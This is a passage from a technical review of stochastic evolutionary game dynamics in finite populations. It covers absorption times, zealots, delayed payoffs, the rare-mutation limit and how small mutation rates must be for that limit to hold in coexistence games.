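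In simulations of a snowdrift game whose payoffs permit fast takeover, with ten individuals and β = 10, successful defectors needed an average of 17 steps under the birth-death rule (standard deviation 4). Under the death-birth rule they needed 218 (standard deviation 169), compared with an average of 165 without selection. Example 2 belongs to the faster death-birth case. On a ring of 100, a successful lone cooperator would need about 5,100 steps under infinitely strong selection.

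### Populations split into groups

If a population is divided into well-mixed groups with no migration between them, absorption time grows exponentially with group size rather than total population size. In Example 1, a single population of 1,000 would stay mixed for about 10^54 generations. In ten groups of 100, each group stays mixed for 585,000 generations on average, and all ten are homogeneous after an average of about 1.7 million. Both strategies still exist in the population at that point in about 96% of cases, because different groups can end up with different strategies.

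*Stochasticity, Selection, and the Evolution of Cooperation in a Two-Level Moran Model* (McLoone, Fan and colleagues, 2018) adds competition between groups. Each group follows its own Moran process, and occasionally a copy of one group replaces another. Groups with higher average payoffs are copied more often, which favours groups with many cooperators. This competition can raise cooperation above x* and even carry it to fixation in the whole population.

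McLoone and colleagues also report that, as a single group grows, cooperators become almost certain to win if the ratio of cost to benefit is below about 0.796, and almost certain to lose if it is above. The threshold is where the two barriers are equal, but 0.796 comes from the diffusion approximation, which gets the barriers slightly wrong. The exact Moran barriers give a threshold of about 0.817. In large groups with a ratio of 0.81, cooperators would therefore usually win, contrary to the published threshold.

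*Two timescales in stochastic evolutionary games* (Lessard, 2024) shows that a population divided into large groups behaves like one well-mixed population when migration is frequent and selection is weak. The payoffs in this well-mixed population are averages over the groups, weighted by how much each group contributes to later generations. The average game can be a coexistence game even if no group plays one. For example, cooperation may always be better in one group and defection in another, but the cooperators' average advantage may be positive when cooperators are rare and negative when they are common.

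Unequal contributions also strengthen drift, much as hubs do. Two groups of N have an effective population size of 2N if they contribute equally, but only about 1.2N if one contributes 90%.

Lessard also treats the opposite limit, in which migration is so rare that every group becomes homogeneous before the next migrant arrives. In that limit, only the fixation probabilities within groups matter. In a coexistence game, however, a successful migrant starts a mixed phase whose length grows exponentially with group size. With groups of 100 in Example 1, the limit is a good approximation only if migrants arrive at a given group much less often than once in several hundred thousand generations.

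### Players who never change strategy

*Evolutionary dynamics in finite populations with zealots* adds M players who always cooperate (zealots) to N ordinary players who follow the Moran process. Even when every ordinary player defects, one can still adopt the zealots' strategy, so the only absorbing state is the one in which everyone cooperates. The population is therefore certain to reach that state eventually, and the question is how long this takes if all ordinary players start as defectors.

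With i cooperators among the N ordinary players, M cooperating zealots multiply the odds of gaining a cooperator rather than losing one by (i + M)/i. This factor is smallest near all-cooperate, where it equals 1 + m, with m = M/N. At w = 1, a defector near all-cooperate is c/a times as fit as a cooperator. If 1 + m exceeds c/a in the snowdrift game, cooperators tend to increase at every composition, and the absorption time grows like N ln N. If 1 + m is smaller than c/a, a mixture remains stable and the time grows like √N e^(γN), where γ is the remaining barrier towards all-cooperate. If the two are equal, the time grows like N^(3/2).

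The threshold is one zealot for every two ordinary players in Example 1 and one for every three in Example 2. With fewer zealots, fixation is still fast if selection is weak enough. For a cost of 1, the critical selection intensity is

w_c = 2m / (1 + 3m − 2m × benefit).

This threshold exists only when there are zealots. With ten zealots per 100 ordinary players, it is 0.20 in Example 1 and 0.22 in Example 2.

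The same reasoning applies to the Fermi process, where the factor near all-cooperate must exceed e^(β(c−a)). With β = 1, both examples need about 65 zealots per 100 ordinary players for fast fixation. Fewer zealots still lower the barrier. In Example 1, ten per 100 reduce it from 0.125 to about 0.079, so the time grows by a factor of e with about every 13 additional ordinary players instead of every 8.

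Zealots can also slow absorption. In Example 2, the absorption time normally grows like e^(N/12) because the barrier towards all-cooperate is low. If a single player always defects, all-cooperate is no longer an absorbing state. The population must then cross the higher barrier towards all-defect, so the time grows like e^(N/3).

For the same reason, adding zealots can make fixation times exponential in games that are fast without them. In a coordination game that pays 1 for matching strategies and 0 otherwise, a population of defectors with a few zealous cooperators is one example, because selection opposes cooperation until enough players have adopted it. At w = 1, fixation is fast only with more than about 21 zealots per 100 ordinary players.

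### Hawks and doves in two populations

A coexistence game loses its stable mixture if players' opponents come from a different population. Realpe-Gomez and colleagues also studied their hawk-dove game, with the same updating rule, in two populations of N players each, where players face only members of the other population but copy only members of their own.

Half hawks and half doves is still an equilibrium. In a single population, extra hawks make being a hawk less rewarding, which pushes the population back. With two populations, extra hawks in the first make it better to be a dove in the second, and the extra doves there make it even better to be a hawk in the first, so any difference between the populations reinforces itself. The equilibrium is a saddle point, which attracts the populations if both have exactly the same share of hawks and repels them otherwise.

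Near the equilibrium, a small difference between the two populations grows by a factor of e every 4 generations, whereas a small displacement in a single population shrinks by the same factor in the same time. Drift creates differences of order 1/√N between the two populations, and these take about 2 ln N generations to reach a fixed size, so a tenfold increase in N adds only about 4.6 generations. Because displacements shrink in a single population, the time until its share of hawks first strays by 0.1 from one half is multiplied by e for every 100 additional players.

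In simulations with two populations, the time to fixation also grew logarithmically. One population typically ends up all hawks and the other all doves.

The same instability affects two players who learn by playing hawk-dove against each other. In the learning model of Realpe-Gomez and colleagues, each player adjusts its probability of playing hawk after every batch of N rounds. The time until one player almost always plays hawk and the other almost always plays dove grows like ln N. If the players forget old payoffs fast enough, the mixed equilibrium becomes stable and their probabilities keep fluctuating around it.

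### Payoffs that arrive late

Mohamadichamgavi and Broom (2024), in *The Impact of Time Delay on Mutant Fixation in Evolutionary Games*, studied a Moran process in which fitness depends on the population's composition τ steps earlier. Their main snowdrift game has benefit 6 and cost 4. Its payoffs are four times those in Example 1, but this scaling doesn't affect the Moran process at w = 1.

With a delay of τ steps, an exact calculation must track the last τ population compositions as well as the current one. For 12 players and a delay of 9 steps, there are already 160,875 possible histories, and the transition matrix would need about 207 gigabytes of memory. Mohamadichamgavi and Broom therefore solved small cases exactly and used ten million simulated runs for each of the others.

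As the delay increased, the conditional fixation time of a single cooperator fell and then rose, levelling off below its value without delay. With five players, the minimum was at a delay of about 10 steps. The calculated time is 17.9 steps without delay and 15.6 with an infinite delay.

An infinite delay freezes fitness at its initial values. A lone cooperator among four defectors is 4/3 times as fit as they are, and cooperators keep this advantage as they spread, so the coexistence game becomes one where cooperation is always better. A moderate delay also lets cooperators spread before the fall in their payoff takes effect, but slower runs last long enough for the fall to affect them. It probably makes many of these runs fail, so the successful runs are faster on average than with an infinite delay.

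These results are for small populations and do not establish how the time grows with N. A delay of a fixed number of steps becomes a negligible fraction of a generation as N increases, so it should not change the exponential growth rate. But earlier work on infinite populations, which Mohamadichamgavi and Broom review, found that delays of many generations make x* unstable and lead to oscillations. In Example 1 under the Fermi process with β = 1, this happens when the delay exceeds 4π (about 12.6) generations. The population then responds so late to a displacement that it overshoots x* by more each time, and the barrier calculated from current payoffs no longer determines how long the mixture lasts.

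## Mutation and stochastic stability

When individuals can mutate, a lost strategy can return, so no state is absorbing. The population keeps moving among all compositions, and its long-run behavior is described by the share of time it spends at each. Economists and biologists often calculate these shares by letting the mutation rate go to zero while holding the population size fixed. In this rare-mutation limit, a population playing a snowdrift game spends all its time in the two homogeneous states, whereas the replicator equation predicts a lasting mixture. The limit is mathematically correct, but it describes an actual population only if mutations occur less often than about once per absorption time.

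### The long-run distribution

In *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates*, Antal, Nowak and Traulsen (2008) add mutation to the Fermi process. With probability 1 − μ, a step works as before. With probability μ, the chosen individual ignores payoffs and takes one of the two strategies at random. Half of these mutations change nothing in a homogeneous population, so it acquires a mutant with probability μ/2 per step. The probabilities of gaining and losing a cooperator become

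T⁺_μ(i) = (1 − μ) T⁺(i) + (μ/2)(N − i)/N,

T⁻_μ(i) = (1 − μ) T⁻(i) + (μ/2) i/N.

The population can now get from any composition to any other. A finite chain with this property has exactly one stationary distribution p_0, …, p_N, and p_i is the share of time that the population spends with i cooperators in the long run, wherever it starts. Moves from i to i + 1 must be as frequent as moves back, so p_i T⁺_μ(i) = p_{i+1} T⁻_μ(i+1). Working upwards from p_0 gives the whole distribution. If μ is very small, mutation has a noticeable effect only in the homogeneous states, where nothing else can happen, and the result is

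p_i ≈ p_0 × (μ/2) / (q_i T⁺(i)) for the mixed states,

p_N ≈ p_0 / q_{N−1}.

As μ goes to zero with N fixed, the weight of every mixed state vanishes, while the ratio of the two homogeneous states' weights stays the same. *Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations with strong selection and weak mutation* (Fudenberg, Nowak and colleagues, 2006) derives the limit for the Moran process this way. There is no such simple formula for three or more strategies, which require a more general method.

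### Counting mutations

Stochastic stability arose as an alternative to the evolutionarily stable strategy, a standard concept of evolutionary game theory. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a small group of mutants cannot spread once everyone plays it. Foster and Young (1990) objected in *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* that this condition does not capture long-run stability under continual random disturbances. A state is stochastically stable if its long-run probability does not approach zero as the disturbances, here mutations, become ever rarer.

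*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* by Kandori, Mailath and Rob (1993) and *The Evolution of Conventions* by Young (1993) applied the idea to learning in finite populations. A coordination game has two stable outcomes, and under the replicator equation the starting point determines which one the population reaches. In both papers, players normally move towards the strategy that does better but occasionally mutate or make a mistake. When mistakes are very rare, the population typically spends almost all its time at only one of the two outcomes.

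We can find that outcome by counting mutations. For example, consider a coordination game that pays 2 if both players cooperate, 1 if both defect and nothing otherwise, in a population of 100 where the better-paid strategy always grows. Cooperators earn more once there are at least 34 of them. A population of defectors therefore needs 34 mutations at about the same time before selection takes it to full cooperation, while a population of cooperators needs 67 to go the other way. The probabilities of these events are of order μ^34 and μ^67. The second is smaller by a factor of order μ^33, which vanishes as μ goes to zero, so in that limit full cooperation has all the long-run probability.

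In a snowdrift game, the same method selects the mixture. In Example 1 with 100 players, a single mutant in either homogeneous state earns more than everyone else, so selection moves the population to about 49 cooperators. If the better-paid strategy always grows, one individual at a time, the population needs dozens of mutations to return to a homogeneous state.

### The theorem for imitation processes

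Under the Fermi and Moran processes the worse-paid strategy sometimes grows, and this reverses the prediction for snowdrift games. Fudenberg and Imhof (2006) worked out the rare-mutation limit for such processes in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*. They make four assumptions:

- Without mutation, an absent strategy stays absent, and the population eventually becomes homogeneous from any mixed state.
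- With mutation, the population can get from any composition to any other, and all step probabilities change continuously with the mutation rate.
- When mutations are rare, a homogeneous population acquires one mutant with a probability proportional to the mutation rate, and the probability of acquiring several at once is negligible in comparison.
- The embedded chain described below has only one long-run distribution.

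The Fermi process meets all of these assumptions at any finite β. With infinitely strong selection, the population never leaves the mixture, which violates the first assumption.

The embedded chain is a simplified process that records only moves between homogeneous states. Its probability of moving from "everyone plays i" to "everyone plays j" is

(probability that a j-player appears by mutation) × (probability that this one j-player takes over if no further mutation occurs).

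The theorem states that, as the mutation rate goes to zero, the share of time that the full process spends in each homogeneous state converges to that state's share in the embedded chain. Write ρ_C and ρ_D for the takeover probabilities of a lone cooperator and a lone defector. If mutations in both directions are equally likely, the limit weights are

all-cooperate: ρ_C / (ρ_C + ρ_D),

all-defect: ρ_D / (ρ_C + ρ_D).

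This agrees with the direct calculation, since ρ_D/ρ_C = q_{N−1}.

The theorem saves little work with two strategies, but with four strategies and a population of 100, it replaces a chain over 176,851 compositions with one over four homogeneous states. This embedded chain requires only the takeover probabilities between pairs of strategies, because different mutants are hardly ever present together when mutations are rare enough.

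To prove the theorem, Fudenberg and Imhof record the population's state only when it is homogeneous. The share of time spent in mixed states vanishes as μ goes to zero, so leaving them out does not change the limit. They then need to find how often the record switches from one homogeneous state to another. A mutant appears with a probability proportional to μ, and the population should then evolve almost as it would without mutation, so the mutant's chance of taking over is close to its fixation probability.

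This last step needs an argument, because another mutation could occur before the first mutant's descendants take over or die out. Without mutation, a population starting from any mixed state has a probability above 2δ of becoming homogeneous within T steps, for some T and some δ > 0, as in the proof that absorption is certain. Since the step probabilities change continuously with μ, this probability stays above δ for all mutation rates below some threshold. Very long mixed periods therefore contribute little to the calculation at any of those rates, so one can let μ go to zero in each part separately. A positive threshold is enough for the proof, but it may be tiny in a coexistence game, where either T is exponentially large in N or δ is exponentially small.

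McAvoy (2015) gives another proof in *Comment on "Imitation processes with small mutations"* and extends the theorem to processes that have a single long-run distribution even if some states are unreachable from others. An example would be a population in which defectors can mutate into cooperators but not the reverse.

### Why one mutant is enough

Mutation counting works in coordination games because the two transitions require different numbers of mutations, and the one that requires fewer becomes far more likely than the other as μ goes to zero. Under random imitation, each transition requires only one mutation, since even a disadvantaged mutant has some chance of taking over. The powers of μ therefore cancel in the ratio of the transition rates, leaving the ratio of the two fixation probabilities. Both probabilities are positive at fixed N, so both homogeneous states are stochastically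 stable in any snowdrift game, even though neither cooperation nor defection is evolutionarily stable.

For the same reason, the relative frequency of the two kinds of mutation affects the limit. If defectors in Example 1 mutate into cooperators three times as often as cooperators mutate into defectors, the long-run weight of all-cooperate rises from 27% to 52%. In mutation counting, a constant factor like this is negligible compared with the powers of μ.

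Payoffs outweigh differences in mutation rates when the population is large. Fudenberg and Imhof calculate the long-run distribution for a coordination game with three strategies under the Moran process, in the limit of rare mutations. When they make mutations away from the second strategy 100 times rarer, that strategy's weight in the distribution rises from 6% to 87% with 10 players, but only from almost nothing to 0.4% with 50.

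The two approaches also respond differently to chance in the payoffs. The usual models give everyone their average payoff, as if each individual played infinitely many games between updates. In *Random matching in adaptive dynamics*, Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof (2009) replace this average with the payoffs from a finite number of randomly matched games. In the model of Kandori and colleagues, this can change which equilibrium the limit selects, however large the number of games. In the Moran process, the limit weights approach those of the average-payoff model as the number of games increases.

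Snowdrift games have a single winner only in the limit of large N. If ρ_D and ρ_C are the probabilities that a lone defector and a lone cooperator take over, the ratio ρ_D/ρ_C is roughly e^(N(h_C − h_D)), where h_C and h_D are the barriers towards all-cooperate and all-defect. As N grows, the ratio therefore goes to zero or infinity unless the barriers are equal. When the barriers differ in a coexistence game, only one of the two probabilities shrinks exponentially with N, whereas in coordination games both do. *Monotone imitation dynamics in large populations* (Fudenberg and Imhof, 2008) extends this analysis to a wide class of imitation rules.

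### The winner in the Fermi process

For the Fermi process, Antal and colleagues give the exact ratio:

ρ_D/ρ_C = e^(−β[(a + b − c − d)N/2 − a + d]).

In a large population, all-cooperate gets nearly all the weight if a + b − c − d is positive, and all-defect does if it is negative. When this expression is positive, cooperators earn more than defectors against an even mixture of the two strategies, and cooperation is called risk-dominant. In a coexistence game, cooperation is risk-dominant exactly when x* is above 1/2. In the snowdrift game, this requires a benefit of more than 1.5 times the cost, so Example 1 lies on the boundary.

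| With 100 players and β = 1 | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lone cooperator takes over | 10% | 62% |
| Lone defector takes over | 28% | 4 in 100 billion |
| Mutants needed to leave all-defect, on average | 9.7 | 1.6 |
| Mutants needed to leave all-cooperate, on average | 3.6 | 26 billion |
| Limit weight of all-defect | 73% | 6 in 100 billion |
| Limit weight of all-cooperate | 27% | almost 100% |

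In Example 1, the population switches between the two homogeneous states. Cooperators need about ten attempts to displace defectors, while defectors need fewer than four to displace cooperators, which is why all-defect has a 73% share. This share is the same at every population size. In Example 2, cooperators soon displace a population of defectors and are then practically never displaced themselves.

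Both predictions contradict the replicator equation, because an observer who looked at the population at a random time would almost never find a mixture.

The term −a + d in the exponent, which comes from excluding self-play, can reverse the result in small populations, where cooperation has the greater weight only if

a(N − 2) + bN > cN + d(N − 2).

Antal and colleagues illustrate this with a coexistence game in which a = 10, b = 3, c = 11 and d = 1. The two strategies have equal weight with 18 players, and the first has more weight in larger populations and less in smaller ones. In Example 2 the tie is at six players, and with four players all-defect has 62% of the weight. Antal and colleagues also prove that the same inequality determines which strategy is more common on average at any mutation rate, not only in the limit.

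### The winner in the Moran process

For the Moran process with w = 1, Fudenberg and colleagues approximate the logarithm of ρ_C/ρ_D by an integral, as in the calculation of the barriers. If all payoffs are positive, all-cooperate gets nearly all the weight in a large snowdrift population when

∫₀¹ ln[ax + b(1 − x)] dx > ∫₀¹ ln[cx + d(1 − x)] dx,

and all-defect does when the inequality points the other way. The two sides are the average logarithms of the strategies' fitnesses over all shares x of cooperators. The Fermi process compares the average payoffs themselves, (a + b)/2 and (c + d)/2.

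The logarithm favours the strategy whose payoff varies less. If 1 is added to every payoff in Example 1 to make them all positive, cooperators earn between 1.5 and 2, depending on the composition, and defectors between 1 and 2.5. Both ranges average 1.75, but the average logarithm is 0.556 for cooperators and 0.527 for defectors, because a payoff below the mean lowers the average logarithm more than a payoff equally far above the mean raises it. All-cooperate therefore has most of the weight in a large Moran population, and its odds grow by a factor of e with about every 34 additional players. With 100 players it has 91% of the weight, compared with 27% in the Fermi process for the same game.

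Fudenberg and colleagues use this property of the logarithm to show that the risk-dominant strategy can lose in a coordination game. It wins under mutation counting because only the point at which payoffs are equal matters. Under random imitation, the outcome depends on the size of the advantage at every population composition and on how the updating rule converts that advantage into odds.

### The constant multiplying the mutation rate

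The total weight of the mixed states is of order μ at fixed N, so it vanishes in the limit. Adding up the formula for p_i shows what multiplies μ:

weight of mixed states ≈ (μ/2) × (p_0 t_1 + p_N t_{N−1}),

where t_1 and t_{N−1} are the absorption times from a single cooperator and from a single defector. Mutants appear in a homogeneous population at a rate of μ/2 per step, and each starts a mixed period that lasts for one of these times on average.

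The table gives the weight of the mixed states divided by μ, for 100 players and very small μ. The coordination game is Example 1 with the rows of its payoff table swapped.

| Game | Mixed weight divided by μ |
|---|---|
| Coordination game, β = 1 | 127 |
| No selection, β = 0 | 518 |
| Example 2, β = 1 | 550,000 |
| Example 1, β = 1 | 11 million |

In Example 1, half of all mutations in a homogeneous population produce a mutant, about 38% of mutants become established, and an established mutant starts a mixed phase of 59 million steps on average. Multiplying these gives the constant of 11 million. With 200 players the constant is about 4 trillion, because it grows exponentially with N, as the absorption time does.

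Proofs of the rare-mutation limit do not require the value of this constant. *Interactive Alignment* (2026) argues in an appendix that the population spends a bounded expected time in mixed states between visits to the homogeneous ones "because the no-mutation absorption times are finite". These times are finite for every N, which is enough for a limit in which μ goes to zero first. Their finiteness does not show that the limit is a good approximation at any particular μ.

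Veller and Hayward (2015) give the usual intuition for the embedded chain in *Finite-population evolution with rare mutations in asymmetric games*: a new mutant either dies out or takes over long before the next mutation occurs. This is stronger than the theorem, and it is not true of mutants that become established in a snowdrift game. A lone cooperator's 10% or 62% chance of taking over includes takeovers that happen only after millions of steps.

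Veller and Hayward study games between separate populations, one for each role, where this problem does not arise. While a mutant spreads in one population, all its opponents in the other play the same strategy, so its advantage does not shrink as it becomes more common.

Antal and colleagues define a low mutation rate as a μ much smaller than 1/N², at which they expect each mutant to die out or take over the population before the next mutation. With 100 players, μ = 0.00001 is a tenth of 1/N². In Example 1, the formula then gives the mixed states a weight of 110. A probability can't exceed 1, so this μ is far too large for the approximation. The correct weight is about 99%. *How small are small mutation rates?* (2012) therefore sets a much stricter limit on μ for coexistence games than for other games.

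## How rare mutations must be

In Example 1 with 100 players, the rare-mutation limit is accurate to within 1% only if there is less than one mutation per two billion updating steps, and the allowable mutation rate falls exponentially as the population grows. In games without stable coexistence, mutations can be tens of thousands of times as frequent.

### Two waiting times

Suppose a mutating individual always switches to the other strategy. (In the model of Antal, Nowak and Traulsen half of all mutations change nothing, so the same number of mutants requires twice the μ.) A homogeneous population then waits 1/μ steps on average for a mutant, which starts a mixed period. Let T be the average length of these periods, including the many short ones in which the mutant's line soon dies out. The population alternates between the two kinds of period, so

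share of time in mixed states ≈ T / (1/μ + T) = μT / (1 + μT).

This is small only if μT is far below 1. In Example 1 with 100 players, T is about 22 million steps. T grows at the same exponential rate as the absorption time, because a mutant's chance of becoming established hardly depends on N when N is large. Mutations must therefore be rarer than about one per absorption time.

With two strategies, further mutations during a mixed period hardly matter. A mutation in one of 49 cooperators has the same effect as one act of imitation, and imitation already changes the composition about once every four steps. The rare-mutation limit fails because mixed periods take up so much time, and it would fail even if no mutation interrupted them.

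The rule of thumb that μ should be far below 1/N² also appears in the review by Traulsen and Hauert, but it is too lax for Example 1. It matches the time a successful mutant's strategy needs to take over without selection, which is about N² steps. For games without coexistence, the rule is stricter than necessary because most mutants disappear early and T is only of order N ln N.

### Measuring the error

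Bin Wu, Chaitanya Gokhale, Long Wang and Arne Traulsen turned this comparison of times into a theorem in *How small are small mutation rates?* They measure the error by the total variation distance between the true long-run distribution p(μ) and its rare-mutation limit p(0):

d = ½ × the sum over all compositions i of |p_i(μ) − p_i(0)|.

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no composition in common. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of compositions. An error of 1% therefore means that the predicted share of time spent in any set of compositions is off by at most one percentage point.

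To first order in μ, the total weight of the mixed compositions is μ p_0 C1, where p_0 is the limit weight of all-defect and

C1 = the sum, over k from 1 to N − 1, of 1 / (q_k T⁺(k)).

For the Fermi process this becomes

C1 = the sum, over k from 1 to N − 1, of [N² / (k(N − k))] × (1/q_{k−1} + 1/q_k).

The product p_0 C1 is T, the average mixed period in the waiting-time argument. The expansion therefore confirms that argument and gives a number that a computer can calculate for any game.

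Mutation also slightly changes the ratio between the weights of the two homogeneous states, and C2 is the rate of that change. In Example 1 with 100 players, C1 is about 30 million and C2 is about 3. Almost all of the error is time spent in mixed states, so d ≈ μ p_0 C1.

### The two bounds

The theorem concerns populations that are large compared with the selection intensity times the payoffs. For any tolerated error ε, it gives one result for each of two classes of game:

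- If a > c or d > b, so that at least one strategy is the best reply to itself, the error is below ε whenever μ < ε/G₁(N), where G₁ is of order N ln N.
- If a < c and b > d, which makes it a coexistence game, the error is below ε only if μ < ε/G₂(N), where G₂ is of order √N exp(N).

The difference comes from the factors 1/q_k in C1. Wu and colleagues label the strategies so that the second one has the larger limit weight. If that strategy is always better, every backward-to-forward ratio is above 1 and 1/q_k never exceeds 1. In a coordination game, the logarithm of 1/q_k is a convex function of k that starts at zero and ends negative, so it is never positive. The remaining sum of N²/(k(N − k)) is of order N ln N.

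Without selection, C1 is exactly 4N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1)), and p_0 is one half. Selection therefore does not change the order of the bound in games without coexistence. In a coexistence game, 1/q_k has a peak near x* whose height grows exponentially with N, and this peak also makes the absorption time exponential.

Wu and colleagues extend the theorem to imitation rules in which the probability of copying rises smoothly with the payoff difference, and to Moran processes with smooth fitness functions. They also consider other measures of distance, some of which change the bound for coexistence games from √N exp(N) to exp(N)/√N, which still grows exponentially.

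### What exp(−N) stands for

For 100 players and a 1% error, the second bound taken literally would be 0.01 × e^(−100)/10, or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁷. The mutation rate that gives a 1% error in Example 1 is about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is 37 orders of magnitude larger. The literal reading is wrong because exp(−N) is shorthand for exponential decay in N. The proof sets β = 1, treats the payoffs as numbers of order 1 and leaves them out of the final exponent.

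The true exponent is in the paper's appendix. With the Fermi payoff difference written as v − |u|i, the appendix shows that for β = 1

C1 > 4√(2π/|u|) × exp[(|u|/2)(v/|u| − 1/2)²].

In a large population |u| is close to (b − d + c − a)/N and v is close to b − d, so the exponent approaches N(b − d)²/[2(b − d + c − a)]. For other selection intensities it is β times this. That is N times the barrier towards all-defect, and the labelling convention ensures that it is the smaller of the two barriers. The largest tolerable mutation rate is therefore

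constant × ε × e^(−N × the smaller barrier) / √N.

The exponent is N/8 in Example 1 and N/12 in Example 2. It would equal N in Example 1 only if β were 8.

The computed bound also depends on which strategy is labelled first. Wu and colleagues recommend ε/(|C1 + C2| + C1) as a safe mutation rate for any process that moves one composition at a time. In Example 2, with 100 players and cooperation as the first strategy, C1 is about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ because its exponent contains the larger barrier of 1/3. For a 1% error, the formula then gives a rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁹. With the labels exchanged, C1 is 1.1 million and the formula gives 4.5 × 10⁻⁹, half the rate that is actually tolerable. The first rate is unnecessarily low because its calculation replaces p_0, here 6 in 100 billion, with 1.

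### Why the condition is only necessary

The theorem guarantees a small error when μ is below the first bound, but for coexistence games it gives only a necessary condition on μ. This is because the proof bounds C1 from below to show that it is at least exponentially large. It replaces N²/(k(N − k)) with its smallest value, 4, and drops the first of the two terms in the bracket. For Example 1 with 100 players, this gives an estimate of 14 million for C1 instead of 30 million. A lower bound on C1 can rule out mutation rates that are too high, but guaranteeing a small error would require an upper bound.

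The published proof of necessity is also incomplete. It shows that the error is at most (2C1 + C2)μ and that 2C1 + C2 is exponentially large, but a large upper bound does not prove that the error is large. A lower bound follows from the rare-mutation limit giving the mixed states no weight, which makes the error at least the share of time the population spends in them, μT/(1 + μT). A mutation rate well above 1/T must therefore give a large error. With the paper's labelling, p_0 is at least one half, so T = p_0 C1 is also exponentially large.

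If C1 is computed exactly, then in both running examples μ p_0 C1 < ε is necessary and sufficient for an error below ε, apart from corrections of relative size ε.

### A 1% error in numbers

The table gives the largest mutation rate that keeps the error below 1%, calculated from C1 for the Fermi process, with β = 1 in the two examples and β = 0 in the column without selection.

| Players | Example 1 | Example 2 | No selection | 1/(N ln N) |
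|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻³ |
| 100 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9 × 10⁻⁹ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻³ |
| 200 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 9 × 10⁻⁴ |

If every player reconsidered once a day, a population of 100 could have at most one mutation every three years without selection, one every 3,000 years in Example 2, and one every 60,000 years in Example 1. With 200 players, the limit in Example 1 would be one mutation every 11 billion years.

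The last column shows how the milder bound scales, but its values are not safe mutation rates. With 100 players and no selection, a rate of 2 × 10⁻³ makes μT about 2, so the population is mixed most of the time. A safe rate is 1/(N ln N) multiplied by the tolerated error and a constant. Coordination games allow somewhat higher mutation rates than the case without selection. If we swap the rows of Example 1's payoff table to get a coordination game, the rate can be about 4 × 10⁻⁵ with 100 players.

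### Selection that weakens as the population grows

The exponential bound assumes that β stays fixed as N grows. If Nβ stays fixed instead, as in the usual limit of population genetics, neither N times the barrier nor the peak of 1/q_k grows with N, and the bound is of order 1/(N ln N) for every two-strategy game. In Example 1 with 100 players and β = 0.01, the tolerable mutation rate for a 1% error is about 9 × 10⁻⁶, only slightly lower than without selection.

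The constant can still make the tolerable mutation rate much lower. With 10,000 players and the same β, Nβ is 100 and the tolerable rate in Example 1 is about 4 × 10⁻¹², compared with 5 × 10⁻⁸ without selection. Deciding whether mutations are rare enough in a particular population therefore requires knowing N times the smaller barrier.

### Three or more strategies

The embedded chain is most useful when there are many strategies, but the theory for that case is much less complete. According to Fudenberg and Imhof, when μ is small, the population spends a share of time of order μ in mixtures of two strategies and a share that vanishes faster than μ in mixtures of three or more. They give no constants, so a safe mutation rate cannot be calculated from their result.

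Wu and colleagues "optimistically speculate" that the milder bound still holds if there is no stable mixture of any number of strategies, but they give no proof.

Part of the answer for two strategies also applies to more than two. To first order in μ, the share of time spent in mixed states is μ times a weighted average of absorption times. Each term is the average absorption time after a single mutant appears in a homogeneous state, weighted by that state's share in the embedded chain. The recursions for two strategies give all of these times, some of which grow exponentially with population size if a pair of strategies coexists. *Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory* (2020) notes that the rare-mutation assumption is more restrictive than it first appears, since the allowable mutation probability falls exponentially where strategies can coexist for long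 periods.

A coexisting pair does not always make the weighted average time grow exponentially, because the average also depends on the weights. In *Emergence of polymorphism in stochastic evolutionary games*, Nunn, Ortgiese and Rogers (2026) add a third type to the hawk-dove game, the Nash player, who plays hawk with the equilibrium probability. They find that a lone Nash player takes over a mixture of hawks and doves with a probability of order 1/N, while the reverse takeover is vanishingly unlikely. Under the Fermi process, the barrier that hawks must cross to displace Nash players equals the barrier from the hawk-dove mixture to all-hawk, and the same holds for doves. The limit weights of all-hawk and all-dove therefore shrink at least as fast as the hawk-dove mixture's duration grows. As a result, the weighted average time does not grow exponentially in this game, although hawks and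 doves on their own can coexist for an exponentially long time.

Checking pairs of strategies is also not enough to rule out long-lived coexistence. In rock-paper-scissors, all three strategies can coexist even though no two can, provided the gain from a win exceeds the loss from a defeat. Traulsen and Hauert give a critical population size for this in the Moran process, 2 + 42/(w(1 − s)), where a win has payoff 1 and a defeat has payoff −s. With w = 0.5 and s = 0.5, it is 170 players. Larger populations move towards the three-way mixture on average. A homogeneous population can reach the mixture only if the third strategy appears while the second is still displacing the first, which happens to a fraction of mutants of order μN ln N. If the mixture then lasts for a time of order e^(hN), the population spends a fraction of roughly μ²e^(hN) of its time there, ignoring powers and logarithms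 of N. A first-order calculation omits this term, which is small only if μ is well below e^(−hN/2).

The conjecture looks too optimistic even when no mixture is stable. Suppose strategy 3 always earns slightly less than strategy 1, and strategy 2 does badly against 1 but extremely well against 3. Suppose also that 2 earns more than 3 in any mixture of the two, and that 1 and 2 are each the best reply to themselves, so no mixture is stable. In a large population of 1-players, a lone mutant of either kind has only an exponentially small chance of taking over. But drift may raise 3-players to a few per cent of the population, and a 2-player who appears then can spread because of its high payoff against them.

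This route requires two mutations, so the embedded chain leaves it out. Its probability has an extra factor of μ, but drift has to cover only a few per cent of the range instead of all of it. In a large enough population, the shorter distance outweighs the extra factor unless μ is exponentially small. With suitable payoffs, the embedded chain then predicts that almost everyone plays strategy 1 in the long run, when almost everyone actually plays strategy 2. This rough argument is not a proof, but it suggests that any general bound for three or more strategies must account for rare routes through mixtures as well as stable mixtures.

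In *Coevolutionary dynamics in large, but finite populations*, Traulsen, Claussen and Hauert use a diffusion approximation for any number of strategies to obtain a critical mutation rate. The population is mostly a mixture of strategies above this rate and tends to be homogeneous below it. Mixed states can still take up much of the time just below the critical rate, so the error from assuming a homogeneous population may not be small there.

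Applied work often relies on the embedded chain without such a check. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025), for example, justifies using it by stating that the approximation remains valid beyond the limit of infinitesimal mutation rates. The theorem supports this only for two-strategy games without coexistence.

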